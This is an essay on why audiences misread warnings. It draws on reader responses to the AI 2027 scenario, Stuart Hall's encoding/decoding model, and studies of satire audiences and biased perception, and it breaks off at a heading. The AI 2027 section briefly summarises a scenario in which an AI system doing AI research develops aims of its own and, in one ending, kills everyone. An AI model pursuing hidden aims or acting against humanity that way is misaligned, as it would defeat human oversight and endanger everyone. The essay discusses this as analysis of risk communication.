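# Why warnings about AI risk get read backwards, and what communicators can learn from reception studies

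## What does it mean to read a warning backwards?

Reception study is research into what audiences make of a text, rather than what the text contains or what its author meant. Since the 1940s, researchers in this field have found that audiences can take a meaning the author didn't intend. Some people may take a satire as praise, or admire what a cautionary tale warns against. The best-known cases involve two comic bigots, the cartoon character Mr Biggott and the American television character Archie Bunker. The meaning the author wanted the audience to take is the *intended reading*. In a *boomerang interpretation*, the audience takes the message as support for what the author made it to oppose.

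Warnings about artificial intelligence reach the public in two main forms. Novelists and film-makers tell stories about machines that escape control, such as Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. Scientists, company heads and former employees of AI companies warn directly in open letters, interviews and forecasts. The most worried of these experts expect companies to build AI systems more capable than people, and fear that the systems will pursue aims nobody intended or that someone will use them to make weapons or seize power. Many of them speak of *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other experts think that risk is remote or reject the idea altogether.

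*AI 2027* belongs to both kinds. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it in April 2025 as a forecast in story form. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the AI company OpenAI over safety concerns and had put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent, by having AI systems do its AI research. One of those systems develops aims of its own. The story has a "slowdown" ending, in which people catch the system in time, and a "race" ending, in which they press on and AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and they responded to the forecast in at least five different ways.

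### Five responses to one warning

Readers who misunderstand *AI 2027* are most likely to misunderstand its date. The scenario follows the single most probable course of events (the mode), which differs from the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened (the median). Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", when AI-run research takes off, had already moved to 2028, although 2027 remained the most likely single year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening and slowing progress. The most probable story leaves out all three, yet if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about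 66 per cent, so some delay is more likely than not. Max Harms, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which itself warns about AI, predicted in *Thoughts on AI 2027* that people would look back on the scenario as too fast because they do not know how to read forecasts. He wished that the scenario had explained this more prominently than in a footnote.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, understood the warning and rejected part of it. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he summarised the race ending much as the AI Futures Project would: everyone dies because the United States puts beating China ahead of human safety. He then objected that only one side in the scenario gets superhuman powers. If defenders had the same technology, he argued, an attack with biological weapons would be far from certain to kill everyone. Steve Newman, another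 critic whom the AI Futures Project answered, worked from the group's own figures. The group thought that unaided researchers would take about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence and that AI would shorten this to about a year. Newman replied that the estimate would fail if even one stage of research did not speed up.

*se gyges response to ai 2027*, posted on the forum LessWrong by a blogger who writes as SE Gyges, argues that *AI 2027* was read backwards, because most people took it as a warning about competition with China and hardly noticed the part about unsafe AI. That reading suggests developing AI faster, which leads to everyone's death in the story's race ending. Gyges's main example was the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said in a podcast interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), that he had read *AI 2027*. The interviewer, Ross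 Douthat, asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

Another LessWrong user called this an uncharitable use of the quotation, pointing out that American policymakers had treated every new technology as a contest with China for over a decade and that Vance had at least not dismissed a pause. Alexander had expected the same difficulty. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he counts the prospect of AI systems skilled at hacking as bad news for people who want a pause, because governments will not want China's hackers to get ahead. The user seems right that the quotation proves little. Vance may have reversed the message, but he may equally have understood it and weighed it against a second danger, or have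 thought the same before opening the document.

Readers can also take the dangerous technology as a goal. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's post about the reception of *AI 2027*, one admirer reported sharing the scenario widely and then asked about Europe, which the commenter thought had regulated quickly, built too little and could not remain a mere user of AI. Haste may end in extinction in the scenario, but this reader took it as a reason to build AI faster. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* made a broader accusation, that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays about the approach of superintelligence, "hyperstition the race", meaning they help bring about the race they describe. People in the technology industry have a joke about this, the Torment Nexus, a horror that a company builds after reading a novel written to warn against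 it.

Other readers treat a warning mainly as evidence about the person who gives it. Gyges read *AI 2027* as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. In the slowdown ending, the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the advanced projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Gyges remarked that a real company would be delighted by this. A defender of the scenario objected that Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI over safety. Gyges answered that a resignation proves one serious disagreement but doesn't show how many of the company's assumptions the former employee still holds. The scholar Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" expresses a related suspicion. It refers to criticism that repeats a technology's sales claims by presenting them as dangers.

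### Encoding and decoding

Stuart Hall, a cultural theorist at the University of Birmingham, gave researchers their standard vocabulary for such differences. In *Encoding/Decoding*, Hall (1980) objected to the idea that a message travels straight from sender to receiver and triggers an automatic response. Broadcasters *encode* an event by turning it into a story, using the codes, or shared habits of meaning, of their profession and society. Viewers *decode* the story with codes of their own. Broadcasters can favour one meaning and narrow the range of others, but they cannot guarantee which meaning a viewer will take, because the two sets of codes may differ.

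Hall proposed three positions from which a viewer might decode a broadcast, and illustrated two of them with a dispute of the time over holding down wages to fight inflation. A viewer in the *dominant* position takes the message "full and straight", accepting both the facts and the assumption that restraint serves the national interest. A viewer in the *negotiated* position agrees in general but makes an exception for their own case. A worker might agree that everyone ought to take less pay and still strike for more. A viewer in the *oppositional* position understands the broadcast perfectly but decodes it within a contrary framework, hearing "class interest" at every mention of the "national interest". An engineer who agreed that the race to build AI was dangerous, but thought their own company had good reason to stay in it, would be giving a negotiated reading.

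Hall also distinguished two problems that broadcasters tended to treat as one. Sometimes viewers do not know the words or cannot follow the argument. More often, Hall thought, they follow it but do not take the meaning the broadcaster wanted, which the broadcaster then calls a failure of communication. Researchers had usually attributed such cases to *selective perception*, the tendency to see in a message what fits one's existing beliefs. Hall thought this explanation was too individual, since readings cluster by social group.

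The term "dominant" in Hall's model fits warnings about AI poorly. Hall used it for the definitions of events that a society's powerful institutions make seem natural. An expert who warns about AI may be arguing against those institutions, in which case a reader who accepts the warning exactly as intended is, in Hall's terms, siding with the opposition.

Hall called the three positions hypothetical and asked for tests. David Morley, a Birmingham colleague, ran one with viewers of *Nationwide*, an early-evening BBC news magazine, and published the study in 1980. *The Nationwide Television Studies* (Morley and Brunsdon, 1999) reprints it. Morley showed an ordinary edition from May 1976 to eighteen groups and a special edition on the 1977 Budget to eleven others. The groups were existing classes and training courses, mostly of five to ten people, and included apprentices, schoolboys, trainee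 teachers, university students, bank managers, union officials and shop stewards. After each screening, Morley recorded about half an hour of discussion, starting with open questions, and analysed the wording of the transcripts.

Apprentices, schoolboys and managers came closest to the view of events the programme presented. Trainee teachers, university students and union officials gave varying negotiated readings, and a group of shop stewards on a labour-studies course gave the most articulate oppositional reading. Class alone did not explain the pattern, since apprentices, shop stewards and black further-education students were all working class but responded in three different ways. Morley attributed these differences to the institutions and subcultures they belonged to. He had also expected people who noticed how the programme steered them to reject its message, but many groups noticed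 and some of them accepted it anyway.

The evidence is limited to a few dozen groups, chosen for contrast, who watched in classrooms and not at home. In *Modes of Reception*, Carolyn Michelle raises a more awkward problem with how Morley classified them. He classed the bank managers as dominant readers, though they found *Nationwide* patronising and sensational and said almost nothing about its politics. The black students also said little about its politics and found it boring. He classed them as oppositional, although he wrote that they had really refused to read the programme at all. Michelle argues that both groups were judging *Nationwide* as television. The three categories mix a viewer's responses to a programme's form and content, and they leave out whether the viewer understood it. Michelle also cites Celeste Condit's suggestion that most viewers understand a text in much the same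 way but evaluate it differently, which would mean that much of what looks like misreading is disagreement.

### Interpretation, attitude and behaviour

Audience studies measure three different things, and a result about one can't be used to infer the others. *Interpretation* is how people understand a text, which Livingstone and Das (2013) describe in *Interpretation/Reception* as dependent on context. *Attitude* is what people favour, oppose or worry about. *Behaviour* is what they then do, such as voting, resigning, investing or nothing at all. Hall's worker, who accepts wage restraint as a principle but votes for the strike, shows how far attitude and behaviour can differ.

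Morley complained that earlier researchers had ignored how audiences interpreted the media. Jay Blumler and Alison Ewbank, for example, had asked trade unionists fixed-choice questions and looked for correlations between their opinions and their exposure to television, radio and newspapers. Such a survey may detect a change of opinion, but it cannot reveal what the respondents thought the broadcasts meant. But in the Nationwide study, Morley talked to people once, after a single screening, so he could not tell whether the programme had changed anyone's mind.

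A reader can therefore misinterpret a message without changing any attitude. Someone who already believes that America must outrun China may read *AI 2027* as a call to do so, which is a boomerang interpretation, and finish it with the same opinions. *Backfire* is a measured change in attitude or behaviour in the direction opposite to the message's argument. To detect it, researchers must compare readers with themselves beforehand or with similar people who never saw the message. Backfire can occur without a misreading, since a reader may understand a warning completely, resent its tone and end up less worried.

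### Misreading and disagreement

A reader misreads a warning when they take from it a different message than its author intended, whether or not the warning is true. Buterin thought an important part of *AI 2027* was mistaken, but that is disagreement, not misreading. Someone who shares all of Kokotajlo's fears has still misread it if they believe the group named 2027 as its median year. A reader who wants to build what the authors fear may have missed the warning, or may have understood it and judged the benefits worth the danger. A reader can also suspect the authors' motives and still understand perfectly what they wrote.

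The test is only as reliable as the evidence of intention, and for *AI 2027* that evidence is mixed. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not recommending anything, though a footnote adds that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". It was evidently meant to make readers see these events as plausible and unwelcome, but it did not advise governments on how to respond. Weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project was still writing that it might start work on policy recommendations. A vice-president who finishes the scenario unsure about a pause has therefore not contradicted any advice in it.

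The story gives less support to a reader who concludes that safety depends on which country wins, because the Chinese company's AI is untrustworthy too. Gyges's answer was that if the authors did not mean to say that the winner matters, they should not have made the contest with China the main plot. That may be a fair criticism of the writing, and it may explain why people misread it, but it does not make their reading the intended one. Gyges also suspected that a co-author, rewriting the scenario to make it more entertaining, had let the thriller crowd out the warning. If so, even the co-authors may not have had quite the same aim.

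Intended meaning is harder to establish in fiction. A film's writers may want to alarm the audience, its director to impress it, and its studio to sell it a sequel, and some authors deliberately leave a story ambiguous. What an author said before publication is better evidence of intent than an explanation given after the public has misread the work. Where no such statement survives and the text supports several readings, a researcher can show that audiences disagree but has no basis for saying which of them misread it.

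## What have studies of satire's audiences found?

The makers' intentions are unusually well documented for the Mr Biggott cartoons. The American Jewish Committee, an advocacy organisation, paid for them in 1945 as propaganda against racism and antisemitism. It then paid researchers to find out whether readers had understood them, and many had not. Later researchers reported similar results for two television bigots, Alf Garnett and Archie Bunker, and for the comedian Stephen Colbert. But the television evidence is weaker than its reputation, because most of it compares viewers who already held different views and so cannot show whether a satire changed anyone's mind.

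### Mr Biggott

Mr Biggott is an elderly white man in a smart suit, with gloves, a cane and a spider's web on his head to show how old-fashioned his ideas are. Carl Rose, known for his work in *The New Yorker*, drew nine cartoons of him, which went to more than eighty newspapers and several US Army journals. Most of the people Biggott insults are fellow citizens who are fighting for the Allies or want to. Giner-Monfort (2024) explains in *The Bureau of Applied Social Research and Comics Studies in the 1940s* that the committee hoped readers in a country united against fascism would see at once how wrong he was.

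The committee's own staff first tested a cartoon in which Biggott talks to a Protestant chaplain and the joke depends on Jesus having been Jewish. After 26 interviews, they recommended it for Protestant churches but not for working-class readers. They thought these readers would find the message hard to follow and that many, being Catholic, would be surprised to see a believer arguing with a clergyman.

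The committee then turned to the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University, where the sociologist Patricia Kendall led the work. Interviewers showed three of the cartoons to 160 non-Jewish, white, working-class men in New York and talked to each of them for one to three hours. The message was missed completely by 31 per cent of the men, and another 33 per cent gave a boomerang interpretation, so at most 36 per cent understood it.

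The men who gave a boomerang interpretation thought the cartoons were part of an attempt to stir up racial trouble. They didn't necessarily agree with Biggott, since a man could take the cartoonist for a bigot and disapprove of both. The percentages measure only interpretation, so they don't show that the cartoons made anyone more prejudiced. The sample was also far from typical. The committee seems to have asked for this group because it wanted to detect prejudice. Forty per cent of the men admitted to prejudice before the main questions began, and the researchers judged that another 27 per cent had latent prejudice. Prejudiced men were especially likely to lose the original message.

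In 1947, Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda, who worked for the committee, described how such readers avoided the point, which they called the evasion of propaganda. In Giner-Monfort's summary, the reader first understands the cartoon and recognises the prejudice in it, then separates himself from Biggott and in doing so loses that understanding. *The Relationship of Dogmatism Scale Responses to the Detection of the Satire* (Johnson, 1976), a master's thesis about Archie Bunker, lists four kinds of evasion that Cooper and Jahoda heard in their interviews: readers avoided identifying with the character, decided that the message was invalid, changed the frame of reference, or did not understand the message at all. *Mass Media* (Mutz and Goldman, 2010), a review of research on television and prejudice, gives the example of readers who found Biggott so strange and extreme that they laughed at him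 without considering what the cartoon implied about themselves.

Those readers saw that Biggott was a fool, which was part of what the committee wanted, and missed only the suggestion that they resembled him. A satire can therefore work on everyone except the people it is about. Satire about a reckless AI company might fail in the same way if employees of real companies laughed at the fictional one and thought it was nothing like their own.

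For its second study, the bureau surveyed a random sample of 692 women in Decatur, Illinois. Most disliked Biggott. Given a list of descriptions, they usually chose snob, crackpot or stupid. While 61.6 per cent said his views were like Hitler's, 26 per cent saw no resemblance. They agreed much less about the cartoonist's purpose. Some thought the cartoons criticised the Nazis, and others thought they supported them.

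The researchers scored the women on how well they understood four things: what kind of man Biggott was, which public figures he resembled, his prejudices, and what the artist was trying to do. Only 5 per cent of the women got all four right, and 32 per cent understood nothing. Well-educated women did better, as did those who already opposed antisemitism. Age, religion, party, economic level and following the news made no difference.

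The 5 per cent figure overstates how badly the cartoons failed. For one question, the women had to compare Biggott with public figures, including Americans on the far right such as Charles Coughlin. A woman who had never heard of Coughlin could lose marks without having misunderstood the cartoon. Kendall and a colleague, Marion Strauss, noticed this when they compared the two studies in a third report. They also suspected that the men had learned to read the cartoons during their long interviews, because talking to an interviewer gave them a chance to think again that a questionnaire did not. The two samples also differed in sex, city and religion, so the researchers could not say exactly how much of the gap came from the method. But the share of an audience found to misread a satire clearly depends a good deal on how researchers question people.

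Kendall and Katherine Wolf ended their report on the interviews by recommending that the committee make Biggott a clear example of a stereotype, make the satire easy to identify, and add another character to represent the tolerant behaviour it wanted to encourage. They also thought a single picture compressed the message too much, and suggested a format with more room to develop it. The bureau's next studies for the committee were of comics.

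Kendall and Wolf inferred these remedies from what readers had told them, but did not test them by showing similar readers a redrawn Biggott. The first remedy is also hard to reconcile with Cooper and Jahoda's account, since the more extreme the character is, the more easily a prejudiced reader can deny any resemblance to him.

### Alf Garnett and Archie Bunker

Television comedies later included the tolerant character that Kendall and Wolf had asked for. In *Till Death Us Do Part*, which the BBC broadcast from 1966 to 1975, a working-class London bigot called Alf Garnett quarrels constantly with his left-wing son-in-law. American and West German broadcasters adapted the format with few changes, according to *Television's Moment*, von Hodenberg's history of the programme and its foreign versions. In the American version, *All in the Family*, Archie Bunker shares a house in New York with his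 wife Edith, their daughter Gloria and Gloria's husband, Mike. In the 1974–75 season, the average episode drew 50 million viewers, about a fifth of the US population.

The American version also gave the clear signal that Kendall and Wolf had asked for, at least on its first night. Before the opening episode in January 1971, an announcer told viewers that the programme would make prejudices "a source of laughter" and show "just how absurd they are". Its producer, Norman Lear, said that satirising bigotry would reduce it.

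Lear was fond of Archie all the same. He had modelled the household on arguments with his own father, whom he used to call a bigot and who called him a bleeding-heart liberal. In *Survey of Literature of "All in the Family"*, Porter quotes Lear telling an interviewer that both of them were "right—but also wrong". The novelist Laura Hobson objected that a bigot could not be lovable. Lear evidently disagreed, so viewers who liked Archie had not misread the programme unless they also thought it endorsed Archie's opinions of Black people and Jews.

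Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach carried out the best-known study of the programme's audience in 1972 and published it in 1974. According to Johnson's account, they questioned 237 white high-school students in a small midwestern town and 130 Canadian adults chosen at random from voting records. Everyone answered eleven questions about the programme and six that measured ethnocentrism, or hostility to groups other than one's own. The researchers split each sample at its midpoint on those six questions and compared the two halves.

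Both halves found the programme about equally funny and enjoyable. In both countries, the more prejudiced half were more likely to admire Archie over Mike and to think that Archie won in the end. Each of the other differences was statistically significant in only one country. Among the Americans, the more prejudiced students were more likely to say that Archie made more sense than Mike, and they watched the programme more often. Among the Canadians, the more prejudiced adults were more likely to condone Archie's ethnic slurs and less likely to see that the programme was making fun of him. In every group, however, most people thought Mike made more sense.

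Descriptions of the study often omit that last result. A summary on Longreads states that most bigoted viewers did not perceive the programme as satirical. CJR's *Opening Minds*, a column on media research, reports that liberals laughed at Archie while conservatives saw him as the hero. Vidmar and Rokeach sorted people by prejudice, not politics, and their "high prejudice" group was the upper half of each sample. Many people in that half evidently liked Archie more than Mike but thought Mike had the better arguments, so they may have understood the programme and still rooted for Archie.

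According to Porter, John Brigham and Linda Giesbrecht, who ran a rival study, objected that Vidmar and Rokeach had not validated their measure of prejudice and had questioned only white people. In 1973 Brigham and Giesbrecht gave questionnaires to 118 white and 71 Black adults in a Southern city, most of them students or members of clubs and a church group. Among the white viewers, they too found that more prejudiced people liked Archie more, agreed with him more and were more willing to accept his racial views as valid. They found no such pattern among the Black viewers, and those who enjoyed the programme most were also the most likely to disagree with Archie. When they repeated the study in 1975, they got similar results.

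The two teams disagreed about who watched. Vidmar and Rokeach believed that prejudiced viewers misunderstood the satire, then became regular viewers because it seemed to support them. Brigham and Giesbrecht found no strong relationship between people's racial attitudes and how often they watched. To separate such questions, researchers in the Netherlands followed a national sample of 503 people through eight broadcasts for *Archie Bunker in a Foreign Culture* (1976). They took separate measures of what people chose to watch, how they perceived it and what they remembered.

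A survey of 233 randomly chosen adults in Portland, Maine, supports Brigham and Giesbrecht on this point. It measured authoritarianism, a trait that earlier researchers had linked to prejudice, and found no relationship between that trait and watching the programme. Viewers considered Archie a likeable loser. They generally disagreed with him and thought him unlike themselves. More authoritarian viewers judged him only slightly more favourably.

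Stuart Surlin's interviews with 265 viewers in Athens, Georgia, in 1972 help explain how people could like Archie and reject his opinions. Surlin measured their dogmatism, or how closed they were to beliefs that differed from their own. Highly dogmatic viewers tended to agree with the characters they liked and disagree with the ones they disliked, and they both liked and agreed with Archie. Less dogmatic viewers could like him while disagreeing with him. Surlin and Eugene Tate found much the same in Saskatoon, Canada, the following year. Surlin concluded that viewers who resembled Archie probably treated him as a credible source and accepted his racism. The interviews are better evidence that these viewers found Archie credible than that they accepted racism from him, since they may have held his opinions long before they watched the show.

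Johnson looked for the same link among ninety students at a private school in Dallas, a third of them Jewish, and found almost no relationship between dogmatism and opinions of the programme. Eighty-four of the students thought that Mike made more sense, and only five chose Archie. Sixty-one thought that Archie lost, and twenty-two that he won. But when asked which character the programme made fun of most, forty-seven named Edith and only thirty-four named Archie, and forty-nine said that Mike was the butt of most of the jokes. A researcher who had asked only the last two questions would have concluded that most of the students had missed the satire, even though nearly all of them had seen that Mike had the better arguments.

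Children may have missed the satire more often. More than nine million viewers were under twelve, but Porter counted only one major study of them, by Timothy Meyer. Meyer concluded that children were too young to follow the issues, so they learned from how the characters looked and behaved rather than from the moral of the story.

In 1973 the BBC asked more than 700 people about opinions that the sitcom character Alf Garnett had expressed, such as "Women's lib is a load of rubbish". According to *Alf Garnett was 'quite reasonable'* (2013), an article on the comedy news site Chortle, viewers found his prejudices "quite reasonable", and the BBC's director-general, Charles Curran, said the report had reduced his confidence that "anti-prejudicial comedy" was possible. The article claims that the sitcom reinforced bigotry, but a single survey like this cannot establish that, since many people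 in 1973 would have called women's liberation rubbish even if they had never seen the show.

Most of the research on *All in the Family* is correlational. Mutz and Goldman argue that a correlation between watching a programme and being prejudiced is weak evidence that one causes the other. Something else, such as age or education, may affect both. Prejudiced people may choose programmes that suit them. And people report their own viewing inaccurately, so researchers often cannot tell what they saw. Random assignment solves these problems, because the researcher decides who watches. In one such experiment that Mutz and Goldman describe, people who watched Eddie Izzard perform stand-up in women's clothes became more tolerant of cross-dressing. This shows that comedy can reduce prejudice, but Izzard was not playing a bigot, so it does not show that Archie did.

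### Stephen Colbert

On *The Colbert Report*, an American late-night comedy programme, Stephen Colbert played a conservative television pundit and rarely dropped the part. This style is called deadpan satire because the speaker gives no signal of joking. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) contrast him with Jon Stewart, the host of *The Daily Show*, who moved in and out of character, commented on his own jokes and laughed at himself. They expected that, without such cues, viewers would interpret Colbert in whatever way suited their politics.

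They tested this online with 332 students at a large midwestern university, who received extra course credit. The students all watched a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviews Amy Goodman, a left-wing radio host, about the war in Iraq. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty" and says that conservatives are right and liberals wrong. Goodman criticises reporters who travel with the troops, and Colbert defends them. The students then rated statements on five-point scales, including that Colbert "pretends to be joking but really means what he says".

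The more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that Colbert meant what he said about liberals, that he personally disliked liberal ideas, and that he was himself a conservative. They were also somewhat more likely to think he was a Republican, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Political views did not predict how funny the students found him.

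Political ideology had a modest effect on the main measure, whether students thought Colbert meant what he said. In LaMarre and colleagues' statistical model, the students' sex, race, age, household income, whether they were Republicans, and how often they had watched the programme together accounted for 16.8 per cent of the variation in their answers. Adding ideology raised the total by about six percentage points, to 23.1 per cent, leaving more than three-quarters of the variation unexplained. For the question of whether Colbert was a conservative, ideology added only 2.4 points.

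Ideology was not the largest influence in the model. Women were considerably more likely than men to think that Colbert was sincere, and the gap was about as large as that between students four steps apart on the seven-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative". Students who watched the programme more often were less likely to think him sincere, which suggests that some viewers learn how to take a deadpan comedian, but it may also be that people who get the joke keep watching. CJR reported neither result in its account of the study, according to which liberals see a liberal playing a blowhard, conservatives share many of the attitudes he affects, and "both groups think Colbert is on their side".

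The average answers do not fit that picture very well. On a scale where three meant neutral, the average student gave 3.06 to the statement that Colbert was only pretending to joke, and 2.99 to the statement that he was a Republican. Conservatives leaned one way and liberals the other, but the averages for the whole group were close to neutral. The finding that Colbert was equally funny to both sides also needs some care. The average rating for funniness was 2.89, slightly below neutral, so neither side found him very funny on average. The researchers calculated that a study of this size had only a 40 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, so it may have missed a small difference between liberals and conservatives.

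LaMarre and colleagues called their study an experiment, but it had no comparison group. To test whether the deadpan style caused the disagreement, they would have needed to show other students the same arguments with clear signals that Colbert was joking, or a similar interview by Stewart. If conservatives and liberals had disagreed just as much about Stewart, deadpan could not have been the reason. About 95 per cent of the students had seen *The Colbert Report* at least sometimes, so many may have made up their minds about Colbert long before they saw the clip.

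The researchers also suggested that misreading Colbert might shape people's opinions. Conservative students tended to approve of reporters travelling with troops, and to think that Colbert approved too. Once the researchers took account of what students thought Colbert believed, the link between students' politics and their own opinion vanished. This could equally be because students took their opinion from Colbert or because they already had one and assumed that a comedian they liked shared it. The researchers did not claim that Colbert was driving opinions. They did predict that satire of this kind would polarise voters, even though they had recorded the students' own opinions only once.

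LaMarre and colleagues' examples from public life also have more than one possible explanation. Mike Huckabee, a Republican presidential candidate, appeared on the programme repeatedly and thanked Colbert for the "Colbert bump" in his campaign. They treat this as a sign that conservatives could take the programme as support for their side, but Huckabee may just as well have understood the satire and wanted the publicity.

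### Which findings recur

Michael Schudson and Julia Sonnevend, who wrote the CJR column, thought LaMarre and colleagues had presented an old idea as new, since psychologists had written about selective perception for decades. But the central finding is more believable because it has been repeated. People who already share a satirical character's views are more likely to miss or reject the satire, or to side with the character. That pattern appears in the Biggott interviews, in Decatur, among American students and Canadian adults who watched Archie Bunker, among white adults in a Southern city, and among students who watched Colbert. It was weak in Portland, and Brigham and Giesbrecht did not find it among Black viewers. It is a tendency, and in the Colbert study, where its size is clearest, it left most of the differences between viewers unexplained.

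Laughter is also a poor guide to whether an audience has understood the satire. Vidmar and Rokeach found little difference in enjoyment between more and less prejudiced viewers, and LaMarre and colleagues found none between liberals and conservatives. So a satirist whose whole audience is laughing cannot tell how many are laughing at the intended target.

Other results are supported by much less evidence. The suggestion that regular viewers understand deadpan better comes from one clip and one student sample. The finding that educated readers understand satire better comes from the Decatur study, which used an index that rewarded general knowledge. The idea that prejudiced people seek out satire they have misunderstood comes from a study of American teenagers in one town, and two studies of adults failed to support it. It is also uncertain how often audiences misread satire. The figures range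 from 5 per cent of an audience fully understanding a cartoon to more than nine in ten seeing that Mike made more sense than Archie, but the researchers asked different questions about different works.

Von Hodenberg counts at least 28 surviving surveys of the audience for *All in the Family*. Richard Adler, who reviewed the early ones in 1979, concluded that viewers clearly did not all see the programme in the same way, but that "we still know relatively little about its impact". More surveys of the same kind could have confirmed that viewers differed, but could not have shown how the programme affected them.

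## Why would a reader reverse a message?

Psychologists and critics have proposed several explanations, some for why readers misread a message and others for why they disagree with it or dislike it. The difference matters because making a warning clearer will not help if the reader already understood it.

### Ambiguity

People may resolve an ambiguous message in whichever way suits them. The best evidence comes from experiments on vision. Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, told 88 Cornell students that a computer would choose whether they had to taste fresh orange juice or a lumpy, green, foul-smelling "organic veggie smoothie". For some students a letter on the screen meant juice and a number meant the smoothie, and for the rest it was the other way round. The computer then flashed a figure that could be read as either B or 13, for less than half a second, and appeared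 to crash. The experimenter asked whether anything had appeared before the crash.

Balcetis and Dunning excluded students who had noticed the ambiguity, guessed the purpose of the study or wanted the smoothie. Of the 50 others who reported a figure, 41 (82 per cent) reported the one that got them the juice. They do not seem to have been lying. When 28 more students saw an unmistakable B or 13, all of them reported it correctly, even if it meant the smoothie. In another version, 27 students saw a drawing that could be a horse or a seal, and the experimenter then announced that the instructions had been the wrong way round. Students who had seen both animals could have named whichever one now got them the juice. But all thirteen who had been hoping for a farm animal still said they had seen a horse, which now meant drinking the smoothie.

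The effect was much smaller when one interpretation came more naturally. Most people see a horse in the drawing used in the largest of the five studies, in which 166 students hoped to see the animal that would spare them from singing in front of others. Among those hoping for a farm animal, 97 per cent reported a horse, but so did 76 per cent of those hoping for a sea creature. Wanting a seal changed the answer of only about one student in five. Wishes should therefore have less influence on how people read a message with one obvious meaning.

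Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, reject the claim that desires change what people see. Firestone's *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* (2019) attributes all the evidence for such effects to a few methodological pitfalls. This dispute matters less for warnings than for vision science, because a wish that distorts judgement could make someone misread a satire just as badly as one that distorts sight.

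A bigger problem is that viewers of a satire have several minutes to reconsider their first reading, unlike people shown a figure flashed on a screen. LaMarre and colleagues relied on Balcetis and Dunning's work with such figures when they predicted that conservatives would take Stephen Colbert at his word. They reasoned that people treat their political group as part of themselves and so want it to come out well. But a viewer could believe that a man who says conservative things is a conservative without wanting it to be true. Reversed readings are not always agreeable, either. The men who thought the Mr Biggott cartoons were meant to stir up racial trouble gained nothing obvious by thinking so.

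### Biased assimilation

*Biased assimilation* means judging evidence by how well it agrees with what one already believes. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the standard study of it in 1979. They chose 48 Stanford students with firm opinions on the death penalty, half in favour and half against, according to Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). All the students read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not.

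The students rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that supported their view as better conducted, by 3.1 points, and opponents favoured theirs by 1.8 points. According to Edwards (1996), Lord and his colleagues suggested that people take arguments that support their views at face value and scrutinise the others. Supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it, although both had read the same mixed evidence.

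Later researchers confirmed the biased ratings but not the change of opinion. Guess and Coppock gave the same kind of material to 118 people online in 2014 and got much the same results as Lord's team. But they argue that the original design could not show that the evidence had polarised anyone, because everybody read one study on each side and there was no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people read for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they were given.

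The students in 1979 had also estimated their own change of opinion, and a committed person may well report feeling more convinced when their opinion hasn't changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarisation in people's reports of their own opinions. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after has found polarisation. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao were slightly less categorical in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), calling polarisation "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

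Biased assimilation is therefore a better explanation of why a warning might fail to persuade a sceptic than of why it would make the sceptic more sceptical. It also has little to do with misreading, since a supporter of the death penalty who dismissed the unfavourable study as badly done still understood what it had concluded.

### Identification and attractive depiction

An audience may side with a character the author meant as a bad example. Viewers who identify with a character follow the story from his point of view and want him to win. Giving a leading character most of the screen time and many of the best lines encourages viewers to identify with him, even if the author disapproves of him.

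Most of the evidence comes from research on Archie Bunker, which found that viewers who shared his views were more likely to side with him. To test whether identifying with Archie made viewers more receptive to his views, researchers would have to show similar groups different versions of him, one more sympathetic than the other. Liking him was not enough to make viewers accept his views, since Surlin's less dogmatic viewers could like him and still reject what he said.

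Too little identification can also spoil a satire, as it did for readers who saw nothing of themselves in Mr Biggott. A satirist who wants to reach the people being satirised has the difficult task of getting them to recognise themselves in the character without rooting for him.

People can also enjoy what a story shows and ignore its message. Critics have made this complaint most often about war films, and many quote a remark credited to the director François Truffaut that every film about war ends up being pro-war. Filmmakers have to show combat to condemn it, and combat on screen can look brave, comradely and exciting. Anthony Swofford, who served as a US marine in the 1991 Gulf War, recalls in his memoir *Jarhead* that his unit watched films about Vietnam to work themselves up before they left. He had not misunderstood the films, because he knew that civilians would take them as arguments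 against war.

Swofford's vivid story is weak evidence that the films changed anyone. The marines had already enlisted, and the same films may have deterred other young men, who never joined and so never wrote memoirs about it. The explanation is still plausible for warnings about AI. To show that a machine could be dangerous, a writer has to describe how capable it is, and that description will make some readers want such a machine.

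### Reactance

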